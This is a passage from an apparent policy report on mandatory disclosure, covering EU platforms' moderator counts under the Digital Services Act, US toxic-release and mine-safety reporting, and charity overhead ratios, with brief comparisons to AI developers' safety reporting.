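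Global teams also make it hard to tell how many moderators serve the EU. X says its moderators do not work specifically on EU matters, so its figure overstates the staff available to Europe. Two-thirds of the Meta moderators in the table work in Spanish or Portuguese, which are also the main languages of Latin America. Social Media Today noted that Meta gave a worldwide figure of about 15,000 content reviewers, while TikTok gave an EU figure of 6,287 people.

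X and TikTok also report people, not full-time equivalents, so part-time contractors can inflate their figures.

Dividing moderators by users doesn't solve these problems, because companies also count users differently. X's second *DSA Transparency Report* (2024) gave 64 million logged-in EU users, or 109 million including people who visited without logging in. X had 1,726 moderators at the time, which is 27 per million users using the smaller total and 16 per million using the larger.

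### What the standard templates changed

At first, platforms could report in any format. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard templates, which took effect in July 2025. Platforms now report on the same six-month periods, use the same categories and publish files that software can read. The staffing template separates a platform's own moderators from external ones. Platforms published the first of these reports in February 2026 and the next in August.

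*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the February reports of the eight largest social media platforms and still found problems with the moderator counts. X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. TikTok labelled seven of the 24 languages with country codes, using Ireland's code for Irish, for example. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators who needed no particular language, without explaining what they did. Meta's counts for some languages still included people who moderated content from outside the EU.

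Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check every file before publication. These checks would catch impossible totals like X's and wrong codes like TikTok's, but they would not show how much of their time Spanish-speaking moderators spend on posts from Spain, or provide the kind of payroll evidence that American nursing homes must submit.

### The Commission's request to X

When the first reports appeared, regulators hoped that comparing X with its rivals would press it to hire more moderators, according to Reuters' *Musk's X has a fraction of rivals' content moderators, EU says* (2023). But X's next report, in spring 2024, showed that its team had shrunk by almost 20 percent and covered 7 EU languages, down from 11.

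On 8 May 2024 the European Commission demanded detailed information and internal documents about X's moderation resources (*Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*, 2024). X had until 17 May to answer on this point and could be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The request added a specific question, prompted by the staffing figures, to a broader investigation of X that the Commission had opened in December 2023.

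Six days later, X defended the cut at a conference in Brussels. According to *X seeks DSA compliance with auto content check, company says* (Kroet, 2024), X's representative, Anna Zizola, denied that the cut was a sign of non-compliance. She said that X had found in its own assessment that automated tools were more effective than people, and that it had hired more staff for its team that disrupts threats.

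On 31 May X revised the staffing figures in its report. The new total of 1,726 was 25 percent below the first report's, a larger cut than the one the Commission had asked about. Nine EU languages now had at least one moderator. Kroet had listed Bulgarian, Latvian and Polish among the languages that X had dropped, but the revised table showed four people working in them and nobody working in Dutch, which X had supposedly kept. X didn't say whether it had hired the four people or found that existing moderators spoke those languages. The timing suggests that the request at least led X to recheck its figures.

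In its next report, X gave a total of 1,275, another 26 percent lower. It listed 12 EU languages, including additional languages, five of them with only one person each. Dutch was still missing, although X had 5.1 million logged-in users in the Netherlands.

As of December 2026, the Commission appears not to have announced a decision on X's moderator numbers. It has found X in breach of the DSA on other matters, and in July 2026 it accepted X's plan to meet its transparency obligations and give researchers access to data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). That plan doesn't settle whether X has enough moderators.

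The disclosure therefore partly worked. It revealed a cut that outsiders might otherwise have missed, and a regulator with the power to demand internal documents acted on it within weeks. But X kept cutting after the publicity and the regulator's request.

In a separate case about scam advertisements, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests giving human reviewers adequate training and resources as one possible remedy. It does not suggest how many reviewers Meta should have.

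### When software takes over the work

Zizola's defence of X could be right in principle. If software went from making half of a platform's moderation decisions to making three-quarters, the platform could halve its number of moderators and still give each remaining case as much attention. But those cases would probably be harder on average, so each might need more time.

Software already makes a large share of moderation decisions. According to INACH, Meta's February 2025 reports show that software alone carried out 72 percent of hate speech removals on Facebook and 89 percent on Instagram. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok processed 91 percent of its decisions entirely by software in the second half of 2025. The Media Leader reported that TikTok had put hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain at risk as it moved to AI-led moderation.

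A lower headcount could therefore mean that a platform has better software, that it is neglecting moderation, or both. To tell these apart, readers would need to know how much moderation the software does and how well.

The published figures on automation are inconsistent. Besides publishing their own reports, platforms must send the Commission a record of each decision to restrict content, for a public database. In the second half of 2025, X marked nearly all of its records as involving no automation, although its own reports describe millions of automated account suspensions. This is partly because X sends the database only its decisions on illegal content, while most of its moderation enforces its own rules. Facebook and Instagram also described extensive automation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

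X's second report contains some evidence on errors, but software looks worse than people by one calculation and better by another. X reversed 17 percent of the automated decisions that users appealed and 9 percent of the manual ones. But users appealed only 1.5 percent of automated decisions, compared with 7.2 percent of manual ones, so X reversed about 0.26 percent of all automated decisions and 0.67 percent of all manual ones. Nearly all of the automated account suspensions were for spam, and spammers may often open a new account instead of appealing, so neither calculation compares software and people on similar cases.

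*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 posts from a single day on Twitter (now X) in September 2022, and the researchers tested several AI models, including GPT-5.1, on the same posts. Every model either missed much of the hate speech or flagged many harmless posts. Some were much better at ranking posts by how likely they were to be hateful. About half of the hateful posts were in the top 3.2 percent, so software could choose which posts people check first.

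Tonneau and colleagues simulated this arrangement using the moderator numbers the company had reported. They measured exposure by users' engagement with hateful posts. In the simulation, the arrangement prevented an average of 24.5 percent of that engagement across six languages. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most of the exposure in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. The differences came from the number of posts in each language and how well the software worked in it.

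This simulation deliberately assumes a slower review process than platforms probably use, so the reported staff might prevent more than 24.5 percent. Newer models may also reduce the number of people needed. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that X could replace people with software without weakening moderation, at least of hate speech. It also shows why no single headcount is enough for every platform or language. The same difficulty will arise if AI developers hand more of their safety research to AI.

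### Whether moderation improved

No study appears to have isolated the effect of Article 42(2) on moderator numbers or moderation quality. Platforms published no comparable counts before the law, and the first group all began reporting within a few weeks of each other. The DSA also introduced risk assessments, audits and large fines, so even a clear improvement could have come from those. The available counts show no general rise in staffing, and X's count fell steeply.

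Researchers have still made good use of the figures. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators in each language with the volume of posts, which would have been impossible with a single total for each company. Languages such as Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55 percent as many moderators per post as English on YouTube, but only 7.5 percent as many on X. On smaller platforms, millions of EU users were posting in languages that no moderator covered.

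Article 42(2) also requires platforms to report moderators' qualifications, and X included how long moderators had been in their current role. In the report for April to September 2024, 422 moderators, about a third of the team, had been in their role for less than a year. X was cutting its total at the time, so either the number who left was much larger than the net fall, or X moved many people between roles. The breakdown adds up to 1,329 people, 54 more than the total in the same report.

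Having more moderators who spoke a language did not clearly lead to faster decisions. X had almost the same number of people covering French and German, but it took a median of 5.6 hours to resolve a report of illegal or harmful speech in France and 1.1 hours in Germany. X listed no Dutch speakers, but its median in the Netherlands was 2.8 hours, slightly faster than the 3.1 hours in Ireland. Speed is a poor measure of quality, though, because a moderator who relies on machine translation could decide a case quickly but wrongly.

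Platforms must also publish how accurate their moderation software is, which seems much closer to an outcome measure. In the February 2026 reports, YouTube reported 98.9 percent accuracy for the software that moderates users' content. But its recall, the share of rule-breaking content that the software catches, was only 0.15 percent. Accuracy can be high when recall is low because almost all content is harmless, so software that flagged nothing would still be right nearly every time. Facebook reported accuracy that rounds to 100 percent and recall of 52 percent. YouTube's software is unlikely to miss nearly all rule-breaking content, so the company probably calculated recall differently from its rivals.

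## Toxic releases and mine injuries in the United States

Two American laws made companies publish measures of harm and danger, rather than inputs such as security budgets, aircraft purchases, nursing hours and moderator counts. Supporters of disclosure often cite both laws as successes. Factories have reported their toxic releases since the late 1980s, and publicly traded mining companies have listed their safety violations in financial reports since 2010. If publishing a number can make an industry safer, the effect should be easiest to find here, because these numbers measure almost directly what lawmakers wanted to change.

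### How a factory counts its releases

In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. Section 313 of the act set up the Toxics Release Inventory, the first record of its kind. The inventory is a national database of the chemicals that each plant releases in accidents and routine operations, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Toxics Release Inventory Reporting and the 1998 Public Data Release*.

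For most listed chemicals, a plant with at least ten full-time workers must report if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. For each chemical it reports, the plant gives the pounds it released into air, water and land, and the pounds it recycled, treated or sent elsewhere. The list had 581 chemicals when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme. More than 21,000 facilities reported for 2024, according to the EPA (2025). Section 313 doesn't limit how much they release, though other laws often do.

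Plants don't have to measure their releases, because EPA guidance lets them choose among four methods. A plant can use readings from monitors in its chimneys and drains. It can subtract the amount of a chemical it can account for from the amount it bought. If it buys 100,000 pounds of solvent, sells 90,000 pounds in its paint and ships 6,000 pounds away as waste, it counts the other 4,000 pounds as released. It can multiply its output by a standard emission factor, such as 2 pounds of a chemical per ton of product. Or its engineers can calculate the release from the properties of the chemical and the equipment.

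Estimates like these can change even when nothing changes at the plant. Suppose a plant makes 5,000 tons of product and replaces an emission factor of 2 pounds per ton with one of 1.2. Its reported release falls from 10,000 pounds to 6,000, but its actual release stays the same. The new factor may well be more accurate, but a reader would see a 40 percent cut in pollution. Estimating by subtraction can also magnify small errors. In the solvent example, a 1 percent error in the amount bought would change the reported release by a quarter.

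The EPA looks for mistakes by comparing reports. Its *TRI Data Quality* page describes searches for plants whose releases changed sharply, that repeated the same figures for more than two years, or that reported different information to other EPA programmes. The agency has also visited sites to check their calculations, but its *TRI Data Quality Reports* explain that these visits were confidential and voluntary, so a plant with something to hide could decline.

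### Share prices and what companies did next

The EPA first published the data in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, tested whether the figures were new to journalists and investors. Journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. To study investors, Hamilton compared each company's share price on the day of publication with the price predicted from overall market movements. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in value. That would be only about 0.2 percent for a company worth $2 billion, but investors were reacting to facts that the companies had presumably known for years.

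Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most when the data came out went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. The South Korean cases lack this kind of evidence, which connects a reader's reaction to a change in the company's behaviour.

But the result could have other explanations. A company that looked unusually bad in one year would often look better later, even if nobody had reacted. Konar and Cohen also had to rely on the companies' own reports to measure later emissions. If the most embarrassed companies were also the quickest to find estimation methods that gave lower figures, the data would show the same pattern.

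Polluters faced other pressures besides disclosure. In 1990 Congress told the EPA to set emission standards for 189 hazardous air pollutants, many of which were also in the inventory. Bui observed in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that many people believed disclosure had caused the reductions, but that the research behind this belief consisted mainly of share-price studies. A fall in a company's share price shows that investors noticed its pollution, but not that investors, rather than a regulator, made the company reduce it.

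In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) studied 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their toxic emissions and emitted less. Every plant had to disclose, so the duty to report can't explain the difference. The result suggests that disclosure reduces emissions more when someone is likely to publicize the figures, although places with many newspapers may differ in other ways that discourage pollution. Households also seem to use the data, at least when it is new. Nicholas Sanders of the College of William and Mary found that people changed their beliefs about local pollution when the inventory added information, whereas earlier research had found no response.

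### How much of the fall was real

According to the EPA, reported releases fell by about 43 percent in the inventory's first eleven years. Three studies give reasons to think actual releases fell by less.

For *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998), Natan and Miller of the Hampshire Research Institute telephoned plants that had reported large changes and asked why. Some had changed their operations or were producing less. Others had changed how they estimated a release, or had moved it into a category that they didn't need to report. Fung, Weil and colleagues later described these reporting changes as "paper" changes. The survey relied on plants to be frank about their own reductions, so it probably missed some of the paper changes. But it covered plants with large changes, where new estimation methods were most likely to turn up, so its results may not apply to other plants.

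De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions plants reported with readings from EPA pollution monitors. The large drops that plants reported did not always match the drops at the monitors. Some of the mismatch may have arisen without misreporting, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic, smaller businesses and sources upwind, which could easily hide one plant's real improvement.

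Their other test used Benford's law, so the two amounts did not need to match. The law describes a pattern in many sets of naturally occurring numbers, where about 30 percent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with a 9. Numbers that people guess or adjust often break this pattern. Where the monitor readings followed it, accurate emissions reports should have too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that plants reported these chemicals inaccurately. The test can't show which plants were wrong or whether the errors were deliberate.

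A third problem is that the reporting thresholds depend on how much of a chemical a plant uses, not how much it releases. A plant might process 26,000 pounds of a chemical and release 5,000. If it cuts its use to 24,000 pounds, it no longer has to report, and the 5,000 pounds disappear from the public total, even though its actual release has probably fallen by only a few hundred pounds. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used data from Massachusetts, which has its own reporting law, and estimated that the thresholds could account for up to about 40 percent of the decline in the state's reported releases.

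If thresholds accounted for the same share of the national decline, the 43 percent fall would shrink to about 26 percent. This figure is rough, because 40 percent was an upper estimate for one state and the calculation does not adjust for changes in estimation methods. Pollution most likely fell substantially, but by much less than the published totals did. Disclosure probably caused some of that fall, though the studies don't convincingly separate its effect from that of ordinary regulation.

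The government can also change the total by changing who reports. Seven industries, including metal mining and electric utilities, joined the inventory for 1998 and almost tripled its total, according to the environmental news service edie, in *Metal mining and electric utilities are worst industrial polluters in US*. Metal mines alone reported 3.5 billion pounds, or 48 percent of the total, which puts the total at about 7.3 billion. The EPA (2025) says releases fell by 54 percent over 25 years. That matches a fall from 7.3 billion pounds in 1998 to the 3.35 billion that Borst (2025) reported for 2023 in E&E News. A comparison starting a year earlier, before the new industries joined, would show a rise of about a third.

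Both comparisons are legitimate, but they lead to opposite headlines. The EPA has dealt with changes to its list of chemicals by calculating trends for a constant "core" list, as its *Year-to-Year Comparison of Toxics Release Inventory Data* explains. The South Korean transport ministry could do the same for airlines by publishing a series that leaves out newly counted aircraft.

Even an accurate total in pounds would not measure harm to health. A plant that replaced 10,000 pounds of a mild irritant with 1,000 pounds of a carcinogen would report a 90 percent reduction in releases. The EPA's guide *Factors to Consider When Using TRI Data* (2019) warns that the quantities alone don't establish how much of a chemical people are exposed to or how it affects them.

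### Mine violations in financial reports

Twenty-nine miners died in April 2010 when the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia exploded. Over the previous year and a half, inspectors had cited the mine more than 600 times for breaking safety rules, according to State of the Planet (2016), a Columbia University blog. In response, a West Virginia senator added a safety provision, which became section 1503, to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law about banks and financial markets that Congress was then drafting.

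The section applies to companies that run American mines and file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Their annual and quarterly reports must list the serious violations that inspectors found, orders to close parts of a mine, penalties, deaths and pending legal cases (Crowell & Moring, 2010). The SEC adopted detailed rules in December 2011 (Insurance Journal, 2011), which require companies to report this information for each mine.

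A company must also notify investors within four business days if one of its mines receives an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue when a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone before it can be fixed. The company files the notice on Form 8-K, the same form companies use to announce mergers and the departure of a chief executive. Mining companies objected that inspectors sometimes issue these orders by mistake. The National Law Review warned that a mistaken order would do its damage long before a hearing could overturn it, and that companies had to include withdrawn citations in their totals.

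Almost none of this information was new. Inspectors from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. The agency has posted their reports online since 2000, as Voh (2023) notes in a master's thesis on the law. Section 1503 is therefore an unusual test of whether safety improves when a company has to report already public facts to different readers.

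*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* puts the number of owners in the first group at 151. MSHA published safety records for both groups throughout, so the change affected only the first group.

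The comparison matters because mines were also changing for reasons other than the law. Suppose that injuries at uncovered mines fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per hundred workers for industry-wide reasons. If covered mines also started at 4.0, they should have reached 3.6 without the law. If they reached 3.13 instead, the researchers would credit the law only with the 13 percent reduction from 3.6 to 3.13, rather than the whole fall from 4.0.

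Injuries fell by an estimated 13 percent. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent, so the drop can't have come from inspectors spending less time at the covered mines. Labour productivity fell by 0.9 percent relative to the other mines, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where three of the four researchers worked. The fall in productivity is a drawback, but it also makes the safety result more believable, because a mine produces less coal per hour when it stops work to shore up a roof or clear coal dust, but not when it only improves its paperwork.

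Another strength of the injury result is that Section 1503 makes companies list deaths in their financial reports but not other injuries. Injuries fell by at least as much as citations, whereas a company that cared only about its filing would have focused on reducing citations.

### Why repeating public facts could matter

Few fund managers visit MSHA's website, but they do read SEC filings, which the researchers called "effectively the billboards of the financial community". Investors may not have known that the MSHA data existed, or may have found it hard to match hundreds of mines with the companies that owned them, a task that Section 1503 gave to the companies themselves.

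Chicago Booth reports that mutual funds reduced their holdings in a company more than twice as much when it disclosed an imminent danger order on Form 8-K as when the order appeared only on the MSHA site. Funds dedicated to socially responsible investing reacted especially strongly. The median fall in the share price was 1.4 percentage points larger. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, put the average loss from such a filing at 0.39 percent of a company's value, or $7.8 million for a company worth $2 billion. Most orders that appeared only on the website presumably predated the law, so some of the difference could be because investors were more nervous about mine safety after Upper Big Branch.

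*Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* (Olsen et al., 2020) found less of a reaction. The market did not respond to coal companies' regular safety disclosures, and even deaths at mines produced mixed results. The two studies are compatible if investors notice an urgent notice about a single dangerous mine but skip the safety tables in a quarterly report. In that case, the notices about imminent danger affect share prices, but most of what section 1503 requires has little effect on them.

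Campaign groups don't seem to have used the filings either. Voh matched 1,125 covered mines with 1,125 similar uncovered ones and looked at 997 campaigns from 2010 to 2013. The law made no measurable difference to which mines the groups targeted. They had little reason to wait for an annual report, since MSHA updates its website every day.

The improvement therefore most likely came from investors and from managers who expected investors to react. This is less encouraging for harms that cost investors nothing. A dangerous mine can bring its owner fines, lawsuits and a forced closure, so shareholders have a financial reason to care. AI developers can harm people without such consequences, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) found that securities filings covered the type of risk behind at most half of 1,901 AI incidents.

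### Doubts about the comparison, and the cost

Listed companies' mines differ from other mines in ways that could affect the result. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety at American coal mines got much worse under publicly listed owners, mainly at the mines whose productivity rose most. They thought this was partly because shareholders knew less than managers about conditions underground. If so, section 1503 addressed a real gap in shareholders' knowledge, and a similar rule might achieve less at companies whose owners are already well informed. Listed companies may also have had more room to improve, and might have felt more pressure after Upper Big Branch even without the new filings.

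Hans Christensen, who led the study of section 1503, has since become sceptical of such laws. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (2022), he accepts that disclosure appears to have made the affected mines safer but worries about the longer term. Companies that have to disclose may leave the most dangerous mines to private or foreign owners that don't have to. The listed companies' records would then improve, but he doubts that the miners at those sites would be any safer, and they could be worse off. A disclosure mandate for AI could have the same problem if it covered only listed companies, or only developers above a certain size.

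Two other studies offer comparisons for the 0.9 percent productivity loss. Li (2020), in *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity*, examined a 2006 law that introduced heavy penalties for flagrant violations. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* examined what happened after a mine disaster at other mines in the same state, when managers and inspectors were presumably most careful.

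| What changed | Injuries or accidents | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Safety records in financial reports | −13% | −0.9% |
| Penalties for flagrant violations | −20% | −6% |
| Disaster in the same state, second year after | −18% to −80% | −11% |

The reduction in injuries that followed disclosure was about two-thirds as large as the one that followed penalties, with less than a sixth of the productivity loss. Disclosure may compare so well because companies chose their own improvements and started with the cheapest, while regulators' demands are less selective, or because the disclosure study overstates the gain in safety. The three studies cover different mines and periods, so the table can't show which explanation is right. After disasters, the production lost to greater caution cost about 2.5 times as much as the added safety was worth, using standard estimates of the value of lives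 and injuries.

### Who counts the harm

The mine study is more convincing than the research on toxic releases, mainly because inspectors write the citations. A mining company can contest a citation, but it can't lower the number by choosing a different formula. Companies do report their own injuries, and managers could discourage miners from reporting minor ones. But citations and injuries fell by similar amounts, so underreporting probably doesn't explain the drop in injuries. For some toxic chemicals, outside monitors recorded smaller improvements than the plants reported.

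Both laws also addressed harms that were frequent enough to measure. In the year to September 2024, American mines had 31 deaths, and the injury rates that MSHA (2025) published imply about 5,100 reported injuries. A 13 percent fall in injuries would mean more than 600 fewer, enough for researchers to detect. The same fall in deaths would mean about four fewer, which is well within the normal variation from year to year. In coal mining alone, according to MSHA, annual deaths ranged from 3 to 15 between 2019 and 2025, while the injury rate stayed between 2.73 and 2.94 per 200,000 hours worked. Anyone judging coal mines by deaths alone would have seen large swings in safety from year to year.

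Reports of smaller AI incidents could one day support statistics like those on mine injuries. Those statistics would be less useful for predicting catastrophes, which may have different causes. Upper Big Branch's 600 citations were a warning because inspectors knew from a century of explosions that coal dust, methane and poor ventilation kill miners. Nobody has comparable experience of what an AI developer's records look like before a disaster.

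## Overhead ratios at charities

American charities publish the share of their spending that goes to charitable work instead of administration and fundraising, a figure that closely resembles a safety ratio. Unlike counts of mine injuries or toxic releases, it measures only inputs. Donors still came to treat it as a sign of quality, so charities show what can happen when readers act on a published spending ratio.

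### How charities divide their costs

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, requires most larger charities to file a public return called Form 990 each year. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), a charity divides its expenses among programmes, administration and fundraising. The programme ratio is the share of total spending that goes to programmes, and the overhead ratio is the share that goes to administration and fundraising, so the two add up to 100 percent.

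Suppose a charity spends $1 million a year, including $100,000 on the salary of one manager. It could classify that salary in several ways:

| Where the manager's salary goes | Programmes | Administration | Fundraising | Programme ratio | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to administration | $700,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | 70% | 30% |
| Half to programmes | $750,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | 75% | 25% |
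| All to programmes | $800,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 80% | 20% |

The manager does the same work in every row, but the overhead ratio falls by a third from the first to the last.

The IRS limits charities' freedom to classify their costs. If an employee spends 40 percent of their time on fundraising and 60 percent on programmes, the charity must split the salary the same way. A chief executive's salary normally counts as administration, except for time spent directly supervising programmes or fundraising. But a charity whose accounting system doesn't divide costs can use "any reasonable method", so the ratio often depends on someone's estimate of how staff spent their time.

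*The Quality of Financial Reporting by Nonprofits* (Hager, Pollak and colleagues, 2004) looked at how nine organisations estimated the split of staff time between programmes and overhead. Only three tracked staff time, and only one of those used the records to classify salaries. Even at that organisation, the fundraiser charged time spent writing grant applications to the programmes the grants would pay for. In most of the nine organisations, one or two people decided once a year, from memory, how everyone had spent their time. An AI developer would need to make similar estimates for researchers who work on both safety and capabilities.

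The ratio also depends on what the total includes. One of the nine lost a grant because its overhead was more than 30 percent of the spending it reported on Form 990, which leaves out donated space and services. Including their value in the total reduced the ratio to 12 percent.

### Charities that report no fundraising costs

In 2000, 37 percent of charities that received at least $50,000 in private contributions reported spending nothing on fundraising, according to The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising*. So did more than 18 percent of those that raised $5 million or more. Some of these reports may be accurate, because volunteers might do all the fundraising or a related organisation might pay for it. Allen, Corradino and McAllister (2024) examined the second explanation in *Financially supported nonprofits and IRS Form 990 expense reporting*. But two of the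 nine charities that Hager and colleagues studied reported zero by mistake, even though outside professionals had prepared their forms.

*Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations* (Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, 2006) used data from 1982 to 2001 to test whether charities understated these costs. Michelle Yetman described the method in an interview with Byrne (2024), *Thought Leadership At UC-Davis Graduate School Of Management*. The researchers looked for signs of fundraising on the websites of charities that reported no fundraising costs. They also obtained audited accounts for some charities, and these often listed fundraising costs that the charities had left off their Form 990s.

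To test whether the errors were deliberate, the researchers estimated how much each charity stood to gain from a better ratio, using earlier findings that linked managers' pay and charities' donations to reported expenses. They found more misreporting where the gain was larger. This is good evidence that some charities misreported on purpose, though not enough to identify which ones.

*Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) studied charities known to have paid for fundraising because the telemarketing companies they hired had reported the campaigns to state regulators. The study matched these reports to 4,063 annual returns from 1,382 charities. About 16 percent of the returns showed no fundraising costs, and another 20 percent appeared to understate them.

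A charity can hide the cost of telemarketing by recording only the money the telemarketer passes on. In an example from the paper, a telemarketer collects $25,000 in donations, keeps $18,750 as its fee and gives the charity $6,250. The charity's programme ratio is 69 percent if it reports only the $6,250, but 58 percent if it reports the full donations and the fee, as the rules require.

Keating and colleagues mostly blame poor accounting. Small organisations with simple accounts made this error most often, and those with especially expensive campaigns were no more likely to make it. But Hager and colleagues found that nearly all the classification errors at their nine organisations made overhead look lower. As with nursing homes' overstated staffing, such one-sided errors suggest more than carelessness, although carelessness could also produce them, because it is easier to forget a cost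 than to invent one. Some charities probably misclassified costs through carelessness and others deliberately.

Managers who believe in their charity's cause can still misreport its finances. UT News' *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance* (2020) reports that, among managers who cared about their charity's mission, those on lower pay were much more likely to inflate the programme ratio than those on higher pay. The researchers think the lower-paid managers felt that their financial sacrifice justified bending the rules to help the organisation.

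Audits seem to make charities' reporting more accurate. In Keating and colleagues' data, organisations subject to an audit were 34 percentage points more likely to report their telemarketing income properly, after adjusting for size and other differences. Merely paying an outside accountant made no clear difference, although Krishnan and colleagues had found that it reduced misreporting. The IRS rarely checks charities' returns, partly because charities owe no tax on them. Nonprofit Quarterly put the share of nonprofits that the IRS audits at about 1.3 percent a year.

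Donors didn't correct for the errors either. Jacobs and Marudas, in *Quality of financial disclosures of nonprofit organizations that report zero fundraising expense*, analysed 8,700 annual records from 2000 and 2001. If donors had distrusted charities that reported no fundraising costs, their donations should have depended less on those charities' ratios. Jacobs and Marudas found this weaker link only for educational organisations. They suggest that many donors saw only the programme ratio, which doesn't show whether a charity reported zero fundraising costs.

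### Why donors dislike overhead

In a 2001 survey described in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009), more than half of American adults said a charity's overhead should be 20 percent or less, the level the charity in the table reached by reclassifying one manager. Respondents also ranked the overhead ratio and financial transparency above the success of a charity's programmes when deciding whether to give.

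Ayelet Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Uri Gneezy investigated the reasons in a field experiment published in 2014, which Uri Gneezy describes in Behavioral Scientist's *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion*. An education foundation wrote to 40,000 people who had given to similar causes, asking them to help pay for a $20,000 programme. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 10,000. One group received a plain request. The others read that a private donor had already given $10,000, but each group's letter described the gift differently:

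- as a contribution towards the total
- as money to match each new donation
- as payment for all the overhead, so that every further dollar would go directly to the programme

The overhead-free letter raised the most money, mainly because more people gave. Peer-to-Peer Forum, a fundraising trade site, reported that the letter increased the donation rate by 80 percent and total donations by 75 percent.

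The letters described the same programme at the same cost, so donors can't have been reacting only to inefficiency. Uri Gneezy concludes that people want to feel that their own money helps directly. A later online experiment, *If Someone Else Pays for Overhead, Do Donors Still Care?*, only partly supports this explanation. When someone else had already paid the overhead, participants still avoided a charity with 33 percent overhead, but not one with 67 percent.

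Some charities have built their fundraising around donors' preference for low overhead. Smile Train, which treats children born with cleft lips and palates, has advertised that all of a donation goes to programmes. A separate group of supporters pays for its overhead. The advertisement can therefore be accurate about an individual donor's money, but it doesn't show how efficiently the charity operates.

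### The starvation cycle

Gregory and Howard, who worked for the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan, argue that pressure to keep the overhead ratio low also changes how charities spend money. In their "nonprofit starvation cycle", funders expect unrealistically low overhead, so charities spend too little on it and report even less than they spend. Funders then take the low published figures as normal and expect charities to manage with even less.

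In one study, four youth charities reported overhead of 13 to 22 percent but actually spent 17 to 35 percent. Their government contracts allowed no more than 15 percent for indirect costs. The finance chief of one charity said it had compared its figures with those of similar organisations and realised that they misreported too. One of those organisations counted 70 percent of its finance director's time as programme work.

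Saving on overhead can make programmes worse. At a network of youth programmes that Gregory and Howard describe under a pseudonym, programme staff spent a quarter of their time collecting data by hand, and one employee spent half of hers typing results into an outdated database. A better computer system would have counted as overhead, but the lost staff hours probably counted as programme spending, so wasting staff time could make the network's ratio look better. A safety ratio could have the same effect if it left out computer security or record-keeping that safety work depends on.

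The evidence that charities understate overhead is stronger than the evidence that low overhead harms the people they serve. Gregory and Howard relied on four charities, interviews and their own consulting clients, and did not measure whether underinvestment left children worse off. Not every charity felt pressure to keep overhead low. In a survey they cite, 36 percent felt it from government agencies, 30 percent from donors and 24 percent from foundations. But their account of the cycle of underinvestment is plausible, and other researchers also found charities with broken computers and untrained staff.

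### The case for keeping the ratio

In June 2013 the heads of three organisations that provide information about charities wrote in an open letter to American donors that overhead is "a poor measure of a charity's performance" and that many charities should spend more on it (Taylor, Harold and Berger, 2013). They noted that the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for especially effective charities, had average overhead of 11.5 percent, compared with 10.8 percent for those it reviewed but did not recommend. The gap is too small to show that overhead makes charities better, but a donor who chose only by the lowest ratios would not have found the charities GiveWell recommended.

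The letter still defended the ratio "at the extremes", where it can help expose fraud and poor financial management. The Cancer Fund of America, for example, spent more than two-thirds of its budget on fundraising, and far more on salaries for its founder's relatives than on its programmes. Ordinary disagreements about how to divide a manager's salary could not explain such figures. The ratio is less useful against a charity willing to falsify its return.

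CharityWatch, another evaluator, objected to the campaign against overhead ratios. It argued that charities seeking money were keener to play down the ratios than donors were. Charities do have an interest in less scrutiny of their costs. Even so, donors who care about results need more than the ratio. As Yetman told Byrne, a food bank could spend heavily on food and still fail to get it to hungry people.

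### How the ratings changed

Charity Navigator, whose chief executive signed the 2013 letter, rates charities from zero to four stars. Jennifer Mayo analysed its ratings of about 9,000 charities from 2002 to 2019. She explained in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charity Navigator Stars Can Boost Donations, but Charities Might Game the System* that a rise from two to three stars, or from three to four, increased donations by about 6 percent. A rise from one star to two had no effect.

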